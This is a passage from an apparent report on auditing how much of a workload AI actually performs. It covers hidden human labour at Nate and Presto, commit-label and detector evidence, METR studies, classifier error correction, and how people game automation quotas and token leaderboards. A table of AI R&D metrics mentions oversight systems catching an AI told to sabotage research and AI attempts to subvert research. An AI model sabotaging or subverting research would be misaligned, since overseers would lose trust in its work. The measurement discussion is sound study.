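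Omitting work from the list an auditor samples from can distort the AI share more than any later mistake. Suppose the software fails on 200 of every 1,000 letters, and a contractor in another city writes them instead. If the auditor samples from the software's own record of finished letters, the share comes out at 100% instead of 80%. A bigger sample wouldn't help, because the contractor's letters were never on the list. Counting failed attempts can also inflate the share. If the software produced a bad draft for 150 of those 200 letters, its log would contain 950 drafts, and the agency could count them all and report 95%.

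### Hidden human labour

In April 2025, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York charged Albert Saniger, founder and former chief executive of the shopping app Nate, with securities fraud and wire fraud. Nate promised to let people buy from any online shop with a single tap. Saniger told investors that AI completed the purchases "without human intervention", apart from some "edge cases". The office said in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that the app's real automation rate was "effectively zero percent". Hundreds of contractors at a call centre in the Philippines allegedly made the purchases by hand, while Saniger raised more than $40 million.

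Fortune (2025) noted that the indictment followed a 2022 report in The Information, a technology news site, that people were doing the work. The prosecutors' announcement doesn't explain how they gathered their evidence, but it mentions an internal "automation rate dashboard" at Nate that could have settled the matter much earlier. Saniger allegedly restricted access to it, told employees to keep the rate secret, and called the data a trade secret. When investors asked about automation before investing, he gave them assurances instead of the data.

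Leiva (2025) reports that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) filed a parallel action on the same day as the criminal case. All of this remains an allegation, and there appears to be no public report of a plea, trial or verdict since.

Presto Automation's case is more useful to an auditor because Presto did measure some human intervention. The company sold a voice system for taking drive-through orders. In five filings between October 2022 and May 2023, it told investors that the system eliminated human order taking. In January 2023 it also claimed "non-intervention" rates above 95%. The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) found that these rates counted only interventions by restaurant staff. Workers elsewhere, mainly in the Philippines and India, were entering the orders.

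In the original version of Presto's own technology, software turned the customer's speech into text, a worker read the text and entered the order, and software turned the confirmation back into speech. A worker had to do this for every order. In a more advanced version, which Presto began to pilot in June 2023, workers still entered about 70% of orders. The same business could therefore have reported any of these figures:

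| What is counted | Rate |
|---|---|
| Orders without help from restaurant staff, at the best locations | 95% or more |
| Orders without help from restaurant staff, average of all locations using Presto's own technology | 85% |
| Orders that nobody had to enter, pilot version | About 30% |
| Orders that nobody had to enter, original version | 0% |
| Steps done by software in each order, original version | 2 of 3, or 67% |

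The last row is a respectable AI share by number of steps. To estimate how many workers Presto would need as it grew, an investor should have asked for the figure in the fourth row.

The SEC's evidence included messages between executives. In one from January 2023, an executive worried that Presto was advertising accuracy above 95% without disclosing that "AI is doing NONE of the work". Presto began describing its use of workers in filings in October 2023, after it learned of the investigation. It settled the case in January 2025 without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC ordered it not to break the same rules again but imposed no fine because of its financial condition and cooperation. By then Presto had sold its assets to a venture capital group and become Presto Phoenix, according to *Presto Automation Transitions to Presto Phoenix* (Mira, 2025).

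An auditor who looks only at the customer-facing app would see an order go in and a completed order come out. Hidden workers leave traces in payroll records, login records and invoices from staffing firms. If a company processes 1,000 orders a day and pays contractors for 100 hours a day, they could be spending an average of up to six minutes on each order, and the company should be able to explain what they do in that time.

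### What each kind of evidence can show

Once the list is complete, the auditor has to work out who did each item on it.

| Evidence | What it shows | What it misses | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Actions in a system, with times and accounts | Phone calls, thinking, and work in other systems | The organisation that runs the system |
| Provenance records | Which lines or passages came from AI, recorded as they appeared | Text pasted from another tool, and where the ideas came from | The toolmaker, and anyone who can switch the recording off |
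| Commit labels | Code changes that carry an AI tool's name | Unlabelled changes, and how people and AI divided the labelled ones | Developers, their employers and toolmakers |
| Transcript classifiers | Who suggested, decided and did things in a conversation | Everything outside the conversation | Whoever selects the transcripts or instructs the classifier |
| Detectors of AI output | Patterns in the finished text or code | AI work in an unfamiliar style | The writer, by changing the style |
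| Time tracking | How people spent their hours | What AI did meanwhile, and how hard people were thinking | Employees and their employer |
| Self-report | Work that no system records | AI that people don't notice, and their own misjudgements | The respondent, and whoever words the question |

A log can also be weaker evidence than it seems. It may show that a caseworker had a letter open for four minutes, but checking whether they understood it takes a different kind of test.

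Provenance records are probably the best evidence for text and code, if the tool creates them as the work happens. They are still incomplete at many organisations, including Anthropic, whose tracing system misses some of Claude's code. Outsiders usually have to rely on labels.

Software developers save their work in commits, which are sets of changes. For *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) searched public code on GitHub, a site where developers share software, for comments that mentioned AI tools. They found 31,726 commits, but many were irrelevant, since a comment might mention ChatGPT only because the program connects to it. Filtering rules accepted 4,882 commits. The researchers checked 100 accepted and 100 rejected samples by hand and found that 88 of the accepted ones contained AI-generated code and 95 of the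 rejected ones did not. An AI classifier then sorted the uncertain cases and added 7,867 commits, bringing the total to 12,749. Its accuracy was slightly lower, at 85 out of 100 for accepted samples and 93 out of 100 for rejected ones.

These checks are good practice, though a result of 88 out of 100 is consistent with a true rate of about 80% to 93%. They also cover only code whose comments mention AI. The search missed any function that a developer pasted in from ChatGPT without a comment, so dividing the 12,749 commits by all the commits on GitHub would not give an AI share. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026), which appeared in the same month, analysed 302,600 AI-authored commits from GitHub, about 24 times as many.

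The labels an auditor searches for affect which AI tools they find as well as how much AI use. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) examined more than 180 million repositories, the folders that hold a project's code and history. They found 28,154 Claude Code commits by searching for the tool's own account. When they also searched commit messages for its signature, the total rose to 850,157, so the account search had found only 3.3% of that total.

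An AI tool's measured share can depend heavily on whether an auditor counts commits or pull requests, which are proposals to add changes to a project. In one comparison, OpenAI's Codex had opened 814,522 pull requests but could be found in only 843 commits, because the usual way of accepting its proposals removes its name. An auditor who counted only commits would conclude that hardly anyone used Codex. Claude Code showed the reverse pattern, with only 5,137 pull requests.

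The way AI commits are labeled can reverse a finding. In Mao and colleagues' data, AI commits changed an average of 25 lines, compared with 152 for human commits. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) identified AI commits from accounts and signatures instead, and found that the median Claude Code commit changed 60 lines, compared with 21 for human commits. Averages and medians aren't directly comparable, but much of the difference is probably real. People who write "generated by ChatGPT" above a function are using AI for small pieces of code, while an agent that signs its own commits is often doing a whole task.

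Even when a label is correct, an auditor needs a rule for how much credit it gives the AI. Khosravani and Mockus found Claude's signature both on commits the agent had written and on commits a person had written with Claude as a named co-author. Labels are also easy to remove. Horikawa and colleagues note that users can replace Claude Code's signature with any text, and that administrators can switch off Cursor's. In one popular editor, the default setting for naming GitHub Copilot as a co-author changed in three consecutive releases. After such an update, the labelled share of a company's code could rise or fall sharply with no change in who writes it.

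Detectors are meant to identify AI work that has no label. Horikawa and colleagues removed agents' signatures from a set of 7.8 million commits and tested whether software could still tell which ones came from agents. Given one agent commit and one human commit, the best detector ranked them correctly about 86% of the time. But agents had signed only 5.9% of the commits, so even a modest rate of false alarms among the other 94% was enough to outnumber the correct detections. At best, a third of the commits the detector flagged were known to be an agent's.

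That figure may make the detector look slightly worse than it is. Commits were labeled "human" if they showed no sign of AI, but some developers had presumably removed the signature, so some of the false alarms may have been correct. A more serious weakness for an auditor is that most of the detector's success came from the length of the commit message and the size of the change. A typical Claude Code message had 73 words, compared with 10 for a typical human one, and a developer could remove much of that evidence by asking for shorter messages. Another detector, trained only on other agents and then tested on Claude Code, did barely better than guessing.

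Horikawa and colleagues conclude that detectors can help decide which commits to inspect but can't replace a record made at the time. They also conclude that counts based on signatures are a lower bound, so an auditor could reasonably report a labelled share as "at least 40%" but not as "40%".

### Asking people and timing them

Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) comes much closer to measuring AI's share of the work than Anthropic's survey of its staff, which never asked how much of the finished work Claude had done. In July 2026, Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked 1,106 employed American adults about ten common work tasks, including how much of each task AI performed. The survey used a panel recruited by sampling addresses, which makes AI enthusiasts less likely to be overrepresented.

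Many workers used AI, but it seldom did most of a task. Among people who design computer systems or software, 57% used AI for that work, but only 10% said AI did most or all of it. For each of the other nine tasks, fewer than 7% said so. Workers used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits. About one in six tasks done with AI took longer than before, and the proportion was similar whether AI did part of the task or nearly all of it.

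These answers don't convert into an AI share. "Part of the work" could mean 5% or 45%, and a worker who does a task once a month counts the same as one who does it all day. An engineer whose code is 80% AI-written could truthfully say that AI does only part of designing software, because design involves more than writing code. Some people will have left AI out altogether. Goldschlag points out that workers may not know that the specialised software they use contains AI. A caseworker might assume the extracted data comes from "the system" and answer that AI does nothing.

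People also misjudge the AI help they notice. In early 2025, METR randomly assigned 16 experienced developers to do some of their tasks with AI and some without. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) recall in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers overestimated AI's time savings by about 40 percentage points, so they must have believed it saved them about a fifth of their time. People who misjudge speed may not misjudge who did what, but the error is a good reason to check estimates of AI's share against a log.

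METR repeated the experiment from August 2025 with 57 developers. AI reduced task time by an estimated 18% for the ten who had taken part before and 4% for the 47 new recruits, though both confidence intervals included no effect. The experiment missed many of the tasks where AI helped most, so Becker and colleagues think the true speed-up was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 without.

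Time tracking became unreliable because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running, and had trouble saying how long each task had taken. If a developer supervises three agents for an hour, a timesheet could show one hour for each task, 20 minutes for each, or an hour for whichever task was on the screen. METR (2026) has since listed automated analysis of coding transcripts among the alternatives.

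A survey by METR (2026) shows how much the wording matters. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the medians for value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on which of three questions people answered. METR had designed two of those questions to give about the same result. METR's staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier experiment. Of the seven people who made the most extreme claims, two had public work that METR could inspect, and METR was confident that both had overstated their gains.

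METR's latest study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, doesn't rely on self-reports or let participants choose their tasks. METR randomly gave each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same piece of software run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. This comparison is cleaner, and nobody has to agree to work without AI. But because everyone used AI, the study can't show how much time either model saves compared with having no AI, and one task may not represent the rest of a researcher's job.

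### Correcting for a classifier's mistakes

Suppose the auditor draws 400 of the agency's letters at random from the complete list and runs a classifier on them. The classifier marks 320, or 80%, as written by AI, which matches the agency's claim.

Whether that supports the claim depends on two error rates. Suppose that the classifier catches 98% of the letters that AI really wrote (its sensitivity) but clears only 60% of those that people wrote (its specificity). It wrongly marks the other 40%, perhaps because caseworkers use the same standard phrases as the software. The corrected share is:

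true share = (marked share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.80 + 0.60 − 1) ÷ (0.98 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.40 ÷ 0.58 = 69%

Working forwards gives the same result. If AI wrote 276 of the 400 letters, the classifier would mark about 270 of them, plus about 50 of the 124 that people wrote, for a total of 320.

The 69% also has a margin of error, because another random sample of letters would probably give a slightly different result. For the uncorrected 80%, the standard error is √(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 400), or 2 points, so the 95% margin is 3.9 points either way. The correction divides this margin by 0.58, as it does the share, which widens it to about 7 points. If the two error rates are known exactly, the true share is probably between 62% and 76%, and the agency's claim is too high.

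In practice, the error rates have to be estimated. If the auditor does this by testing the classifier on 100 letters known to be written by AI and 100 known to be written by people, the margin grows to about 9 points, for a range of 60% to 78%. The claim still looks too high, but that conclusion depends on the test letters resembling the ones in the sample. If the classifier really cleared 90% of human letters instead of 60%, the corrected share would be just under 80%, and the agency would be right. The auditor can sometimes tell that something is wrong because the result is impossible. For example, if the classifier had marked only 35% of the letters as AI-written, the formula would give a share of −9%.

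The calculation also assumes that each letter is a separate piece of evidence. Suppose all 400 came from 20 caseworkers, with 20 letters each. Someone who dislikes the software probably writes most of their letters by hand, so their twentieth letter adds little to the evidence from the first 19. Statisticians multiply the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of letters per person and *r* is the correlation between letters by the same person. Even a correlation of 0.1 would widen the 7-point margin to 11.5 points. The top of the range would then be just over 80%, and the auditor could no longer rule out the agency's figure. Epoch AI allowed for this in its worker survey by treating each respondent, rather than each task, as the sampled unit.

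A simpler method, which doesn't require sensitivity or specificity, is to hand-check separate random samples of the letters the classifier marked and those it didn't. In this example, about 84.5% of the marked letters and 7% of the unmarked ones would turn out to be the AI's work. The share is then 0.80 × 84.5% + 0.20 × 7%, which is again 69%. Mao and colleagues apparently checked their classifier this way, so it would be a mistake to use their 88% and 95% as sensitivity and specificity in the first formula.

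For a job this small, the classifier may not be worth much. Even if it were run on every letter the agency sent, uncertainty in its error rates would leave a margin of about 6 points. Checking 200 randomly chosen letters by hand, without the classifier, would give a margin of 6.4 points. Combining the two would be somewhat better than either. Hand-checking also produces errors, especially where a caseworker rewrote about half of a letter, so two people should check some of the same letters independently. If the records for 20 of 400 hand-checked letters are missing, the auditor can calculate the share twice, counting those letters first as all the AI's work and then as all human work. This widens the range by 5 points, but it removes any advantage from losing the records.

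### Checking AI companies from outside

Nate and Presto had reasons to exaggerate what AI did. A company that develops AI might prefer to understate it, fearing that governments will intervene if AI does most of the work of building better AI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking AI's part in AI research and its effects, and raises this concern about them because companies would collect most of the data themselves.

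| Source | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's performance on research tasks; AI alone compared with people and mixed teams; how often oversight systems catch an AI told to sabotage research; tests for misaligned behaviour; falls in the computing power needed for a given result |
| Surveys | Staff views of AI use and productivity; AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
| Operations | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI's work under different levels of review; attempts by AI to subvert research |
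| Organisation | Number and performance of researchers; how the company uses its computing power; capital share of research spending; what AI may do without approval |

None of these is an AI share, and Chan and colleagues recommend using them in combination. Two of them come fairly close.

To measure how researchers spend their time, software would classify the activity on their screens. Some categories cover the research itself, such as writing code, designing experiments and analysing results. Others cover work with AI, such as giving it instructions and reviewing its output. Chan and colleagues would regard a large shift from doing the research to working with AI as strong evidence of automation.

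Tracking software avoids relying on people's memories, but it would miss thinking away from the computer and could miss automation that needs little attention. A change in the company's priorities could also shift the figures. In the benefit office, the caseworker spends their time on the documents and the decision, so the software might record very little contact with AI, even though AI does 58% of the work by human-equivalent time.

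The capital share is what the company spends on computing for research and development, divided by everything it spends on research and development. Suppose a company spends $600 million on computing, $300 million on staff and $100 million on other costs. Its capital share is 60%. If AI agents replace some of the staff, the share should rise. But it would also rise, to 69%, if the price of computing went up by half and nothing else changed. A larger training run would raise it too. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest reading the share alongside a breakdown of how the company uses its computing power, which would separate the computing used by agents that help staff from the computing used to train new models.

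An outsider could check the capital share more easily, because companies already keep accounts for tax and budgeting. The auditor would need invoices, payroll records and enough records from the computing clusters to confirm which jobs were research. To estimate how often the software misclassified activities in the time data, the auditor would need a random sample of the original screen recordings. Researchers may reasonably object to that, and the recordings would contain many of the company's secrets. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organisations could run some of the data collection, using the same method at every company, and that companies could show the most sensitive results only to auditors or governments.

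METR's assessment of Anthropic gives some idea of how such an audit works. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks on it, interviewed about 15 employees, and saw internal performance data, staffing figures and employee surveys. METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.1 to 2.9 times their earlier pace, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks.

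METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR was able to publish its main conclusions and disclose which of them depended on redacted material. That is considerably better than a company's word alone, but nobody else can repeat the analysis. An auditor checking an AI share under similar restrictions could still publish the definition, the sampling method, and the error rates. These would let readers at least recompute the range without revealing what the company is building.

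## Automation quotas and how they are gamed

Governments and employers that want people to use more AI rarely set a target for the share of work that AI does. Most count something easier to measure, such as the number of services that use AI, companies that have adopted it, staff who open it each week, or tokens used. A few conferences and competitions ask how much of a finished work came from AI, and the Oscars now restrict that amount.

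An auditor can estimate and correct for the errors of a classifier that mislabels letters, because those errors don't come from an incentive to raise the AI share. But staff whose promotions depend on the share have that incentive, and they can change the work as well as the records.

### Government targets

In April 2026 the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced that within two years it would move half of its work to agentic AI, meaning AI systems that carry out a series of actions on their own. The Government of Dubai Media Office's official text, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, applies the 50% to "government sectors, services, and operations" but doesn't explain how to count them. Health is a sector, renewing a licence is a service and paying suppliers is presumably an operation, and it is hard to see how such different things could be added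 into one total.

Officials and news reports have since described the target in several other ways. In August, ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) described it as covering "operations, services, and tasks". In October, the country's AI minister, Omar Al Olama, said AI agents would deliver 50% of federal services within two years (خليل, 2026, *عمر العلماء*). The Cabinet approved a full strategy on 25 November. Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) describes its aim as a move to models "supported by Agentic AI" across half of operations, services and procedures. Two days later, Gokulan (2026), in *UAE's next AI leap*, gave the list as "sectors, services and processes".

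Some of this variation probably comes from translation and loose drafting, but delivering a service is very different from supporting one. In the benefit office, the whole application is one service. The AI system supports that service but doesn't deliver it, because the caseworker checks the documents and decides, so the office would score 0% on the October wording and 100% on the November wording. Its AI share by human-equivalent time is 58% under both wordings.

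*Agentic AI for Government Services* (2026), on the UAE Government's own portal, comes closest to a definition. It describes agentic AI as a type of AI that can understand requests, analyse information and carry out tasks on a user's behalf. That helps to decide which software counts, but it doesn't specify how much of a service an agent has to handle before the service counts.

The same page says the framework "mandates" the 50% by 2028. The April and May announcements mention no legal penalty for missing the target, but the April text says the performance of ministers, directors general and government bodies will depend partly on how well and how fast they adopt the change. The people in charge will therefore probably treat the target as binding.

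In May the UAE Cabinet told every ministry and federal body to form a team, led by its own minister or head, to convert at least half of its services and operations. According to the Government of Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*, these teams will also set targets and choose the indicators for assessing results. A minister whose performance depends on the percentage therefore leads the team that decides how to measure it. This looks like the weakest point of the plan, and a central counting rule would fix much of it.

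Each body also chooses what to convert first. Sharjah24 (2026) reports that officials discussed criteria such as the number of transactions, clear procedures, data readiness and existing levels of automation. These criteria are sensible for a first project, but a ministry that keeps using them will convert the easier half of its services. Suppose it converts the five simplest of its ten services. That is 50% of its services, but those five might account for 80% of applications and only 30% of staff hours.

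Better figures may come later. Middle East AI News reported in September that the government surveyed its services, operations and tasks to set priorities in the project's first phase. If it published that survey as a fixed list, outsiders would at least know what the percentage was measured against. Middle East AI News' *UAE government bodies target 75% AI agent deployment* reports that the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs and the Presidential Court have each set themselves a goal of 75%, but neither number means much until the list is published.

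The Decoder's *The UAE wants half its government run by autonomous AI agents* argues that AI systems still make errors and can amplify bias, and that hardly anyone will be able to hold them to account because the UAE lacks democratic checks and restricts its press. The same conditions would make it hard to challenge an inflated automation percentage.

The emirate of Dubai added a two-year programme for private companies in May. The official announcement, the Government of Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed launches new initiative to transition Dubai’s private sector*, describes training, start-up incubators and investment funds. It contains no percentage, duty for companies or penalty. The Next Web's *Every government has an AI strategy* (2026) calls the programme the most aggressive private-sector AI mandate that any government has issued, but "mandate" seems too strong.

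The plan that followed in June does have numerical targets, which Middle East AI News' *Dubai plans to equip 295,000 firms with Agentic AI in two years* lists as 295,000 companies, 100 specialised AI assistants and 50 new agentic AI companies. All three targets count companies or assistants, so Dubai could reach them without anyone knowing what fraction of any company's work AI does. The Next Web describes the risk of "performative adoption", in which companies install agents to satisfy the government rather than to solve a problem. That is less likely without a legal duty, but a company might still install an agent to qualify for support and then leave it idle.

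### Employer targets

Amazon set out to have more than 80% of its developers use AI every week. Wilkins's *Amazon Employees Forced to Hit Quotas on AI Use* relays a Financial Times report that the company also gave individual employees usage targets and ran a leaderboard of the tokens they consumed. Some staff responded with what engineers call "tokenmaxxing" and gave personal tasks to MeshClaw, Amazon's in-house AI agent. "Some people are just using MeshClaw to maximise their token usage," one of them told the newspaper.

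The 80% target gave people little reason to do this, because they could meet it by asking one question a week, but the leaderboard did give them a reason, because it set no number of tokens that was enough.

Both of Amazon's targets measured use of AI, not the share of work it did. If 80 of 100 developers ask an AI one question in a week and write all their code by hand, the company meets its 80% weekly target with an AI share close to zero. If 50 developers hand all their coding to agents and the other 50 never use AI, the AI share of the code might be about half, but the company misses the target by 30 points.

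Amazon told the Financial Times that thousands of its employees automate repetitive tasks each day and that it is committed to using AI safely. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon had also told staff their token use would not count in performance reviews. Several employees said they thought managers were watching their token use anyway.

*A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) describes "Claudeonomics", an employee-built leaderboard that tracked more than 85,000 Meta employees, listed the top 250 and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". Staff used over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, an average of about 700 million each. The top user used 281 billion, about 400 times the average. Some employees left agents running for hours to raise their totals.

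In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely estimates that that many tokens would cost $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, though Meta presumably pays much less. Engineers at Meta told Gergely that people at the top of the leaderboard were producing throwaway work. One linked some outages to colleagues who cared more about generating large amounts of code than about its quality.

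Claudeonomics closed two days after The Information reported on it, and accounts of the closure differ. Gergely writes that Meta abolished it after a backlash on social media. Meta told Fortune that the employee took it down without the company asking. According to the notice left on the dashboard, it closed because people had shared its data outside Meta. Meta also had an official dashboard of token use for software engineers, so the measuring continued.

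One long-serving Meta engineer speculated that the company wanted the extra usage because records of people working with AI can help train its next coding model. If so, staff who wasted tokens were doing roughly what the company hoped for, although records of throwaway work don't seem like very good training material.

Microsoft's dashboards come closer to an AI share, because they also track the percentage of code written by AI. An engineer there, fairly new and worried about job security, described three ways of looking busy with AI:

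- asking it questions that the documentation already answers, which takes ten times as long;
- having it build a prototype of a feature that the engineer never intends to finish;
- giving an agent work that would be quicker by hand, then watching it fail.

The first two use up tokens but don't change the code percentage, if Microsoft counts only code that ends up in a product. The third could raise the percentage whenever the agent succeeds.

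Salesforce showed its engineers a minimum expected spend on the AI coding tools Claude Code and Cursor, recently $100 and $70 respectively. Engineers could also look up what any colleague had spent, and many used this to aim slightly above the average. If everyone aimed 5% above the previous month's average, spending would rise by about 80% in a year even if nobody found a new use for AI.

These accounts are good evidence that the gaming happens, but they all come from small numbers of engineers, most of them anonymous, so they can't reliably show how common it is.

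The leaderboards can reasonably be defended as a way to get people to try AI tools. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Fortune that the gaming didn't sound healthy, but that people are rigid in how they work and most won't try something new without an incentive. Shopify, an online shopping company, seems to have benefited from its leaderboard in 2025, when many developers were still experimenting with AI tools. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, asked the top spenders what they were doing, in case it was worth celebrating. Shopify has since renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" so that people don't compete to top it.

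Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, goes further and says his best engineer spends the equivalent of a salary on tokens and is five to ten times as productive as a result. We can infer little about other engineers from this, since he picked his best one, and a colleague who spends the same amount on prototypes that are thrown away won't get the same result. The defence of quotas is strongest when most staff haven't tried the tool. Once they have, using another million tokens is very weak evidence that they learned anything.

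### Entry rules for conferences and films

Agents4Science, a research conference first held in 2025, came closer to requiring AI to do a share of the work. It asked for papers with an AI system as first author, and asked the human authors to fill in a checklist of how much AI had contributed to the hypothesis, experiments, analysis and writing. But authors rated their own papers, and at a conference for AI-led research they had a reason to understate their own work.

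A film festival with a minimum AI share would have to decide what to count and how to assign credit before judging entries. Suppose it requires AI to generate 70% of each film. A ten-minute film with seven minutes of AI-generated pictures passes if the festival counts running time. If the festival instead counts script, voices, music and pictures equally, and AI gets credit only for the pictures because people made the rest, the same film scores 25%.

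The Oscars have a human-authorship rule, the opposite of an automation quota. The Next Web's *The Academy has not banned AI from the Oscars* reports that, for the March 2027 ceremony, acting nominations can go only to roles "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent", and screenplays must be "human-authored". Producers must sign an affidavit, and the Academy, which awards the Oscars, can ask for more information about a film's use of AI. Film-makers can still use AI for visual effects, sound and editing.

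This rule has no percentage, so nobody can satisfy it by splitting scenes into smaller scenes. It still depends on a rule for assigning credit. The Next Web interprets the requirement as allowing AI as an aid, like research or a conversation with a colleague. A writer who asked AI for fifty versions of every scene, chose one and revised it might sign the affidavit in good faith, though another writer might consider that a lie.

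Under an automation quota, an investigator would look for AI use that had no purpose. Where producers instead gain by leaving AI use out of their reports, the investigator would look for use missing from the records.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that a statistical relationship tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. Roytburg quotes the popular version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

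Suppose the benefits agency notices that offices with a higher AI share clear their applications faster, and orders every office to reach 75%. An office at 60% could reach 80%, or 4 of 5 steps, by buying and testing software that checks supporting documents, which might take a year. It could also reach exactly 75% in an afternoon by dividing the letter into four steps on its official list.

Before the order, a high share suggested that an office had found good uses for AI, because offices had no other reason to raise it. After the order, it could also mean that the manager had edited a list. Even if the average share rises every month, the agency can no longer infer that applicants are getting faster decisions.

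How quickly a measure deteriorates depends on how much easier it is to fake than to improve, and on how likely somebody is to notice. People therefore go too far when they cite Goodhart's law as if every target were doomed, as they sometimes do. Token counts are about as easy to fake as a measure can be, since an employee can waste millions of tokens while away from their desk. An AI share with a published unit, weight, boundary and credit rule is harder to fake, though not by as much as one would hope.

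### Six ways to raise an AI share

The targets at Amazon, Meta and Salesforce counted how much employees used AI, so the results are only indirect evidence of how people would respond to a quota for the AI share itself. The table shows the effect of six gaming methods on the benefit office. None of these methods transfers a necessary step from a caseworker to AI.

| What the office does | Share by steps | Share by human-equivalent time | Evidence that people do this |
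|---|---|---|---|
| Splits the AI-written letter into four steps | 60% → 75% | 58% → 58% | Inferred |
| Has AI write two extra documents that nobody needs | 60% → 71% | 58% → 72% | Documented for token counts, inferred for shares |
| Passes the caseworker's finished document check through AI | 60% → 80% | 58% → 83% | Inferred |
| Relabels an old calculator program as AI | 40% → 60% | 50% → 58% | Inferred |
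| Sends the hardest fifth of applications elsewhere | 48% → 60% | 39% → 58% | Inferred |
| Moves the document check outside the boundary | 60% → 75% | 58% → 78% | Documented in claims to investors, inferred for quotas |

Weighting by human-equivalent time defeats only the first method. It doesn't stop an office from adding needless work, because a pointless summary that would take a person 15 minutes adds 15 minutes to both AI's part and the total. If AI did *a* of *n* steps and the office has it do *m* needless ones as well, the share by steps becomes (*a* + *m*)/(*n* + *m*). Fifteen needless documents would raise the office's AI share from 60% to 90%. This is the equivalent, for a share, of the Microsoft engineer's unwanted prototypes. It is probably the method staff are most likely to use, because they have already learned it.

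A caseworker can exploit the credit rule by passing finished work through AI. The caseworker checks the documents as usual, types up the findings and asks the AI system to reword them. If the rule credits whoever produced the final text, the AI system gets credit for the whole step. An edit history would show that nearly all of the wording changed. A rule that credits whoever reached the findings would leave the share at 60%, but somebody would have to read the caseworker's notes to apply it.

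The row for relabelling assumes a different office, where AI extracts the data and writes the letter while a twenty-year-old program calculates the entitlement. The program is neither a person nor AI, so its step counts toward the total but not toward AI's share. A manager could relabel it as AI without quite lying, since some definitions of AI are broad enough to cover robotics. Relabelling is also the easiest method to prevent. The UAE portal's definition, for instance, would exclude the program because it can't understand a request.

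For the fifth method, suppose the AI system can't handle applications from self-employed people. They make up 200 of every 1,000 applications, and each takes a caseworker two hours from start to finish. With those cases included, the AI does 2,400 of 5,000 steps, or 48%. If the office transfers them to a specialist team whose work nobody measures, the AI's share returns to 60%. The transfer is hard to challenge because there may be good reasons for a specialist team.

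The clearest precedent for moving human work outside the boundary is Presto, which left its overseas workers out of its "non-intervention" rate. Presto was trying to impress investors and had no quota to meet, but the same omission would help an office meet one. In the benefit office, the manager could transfer the document check to a "verification unit" down the corridor. A person would still spend 15 minutes on the applicant's documents, but the office would no longer have to count that time.

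The office can also combine these methods. If it splits the letter, adds two needless documents and moves the document check, AI does 8 of the remaining 9 steps, or 89%. Measured by human-equivalent time, AI does 65 of the 75 minutes of work, or 87%.

A manager can also meet a quota without manipulating anything, by giving the AI system work it does badly. Suppose the office lets the system check supporting documents even though it misses forged payslips. The AI share rises to 80%, and an auditor would confirm the figure. The Microsoft engineer's third habit, using an agent by default when working by hand would be faster, is a small version of this. I worry less about an engineer wasting an hour than about an applicant losing a benefit.

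### Remedies and how they fail

The most direct remedy is to measure the results the agency wants, such as correct payments and short waits. For example, the UAE's November strategy aims to cut the time government operations take by at least half and to improve the quality and accuracy of government output by 90%.

Outcome measures can also be gamed. In the office where 200 of every 1,000 applications are difficult, caseworkers spend 25 minutes on each ordinary application and 120 on each difficult one, an average of 44. Sending the difficult ones elsewhere cuts the average to 25 minutes, a 43% reduction, although no application is processed any faster. A target for average time therefore needs to cover every application, including those sent elsewhere.

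An office that already gets 95% of decisions right can't meet a target of improving accuracy by 90%, because it would have to get about 180% right. If the target means 90% fewer errors, the office has to go from 50 wrong decisions per 1,000 to five, and someone has to find the errors to count them. Counting successful appeals would be convenient, but it would reward an office that made appeals harder to file.

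If the agency could measure outcomes well, it might not need an automation quota. An office that pays people correctly and quickly with an AI share of 40% has presumably found the right share for its work. The best reason to keep a quota is probably that outcomes take a year or more to measure and managers want an earlier sign of progress.

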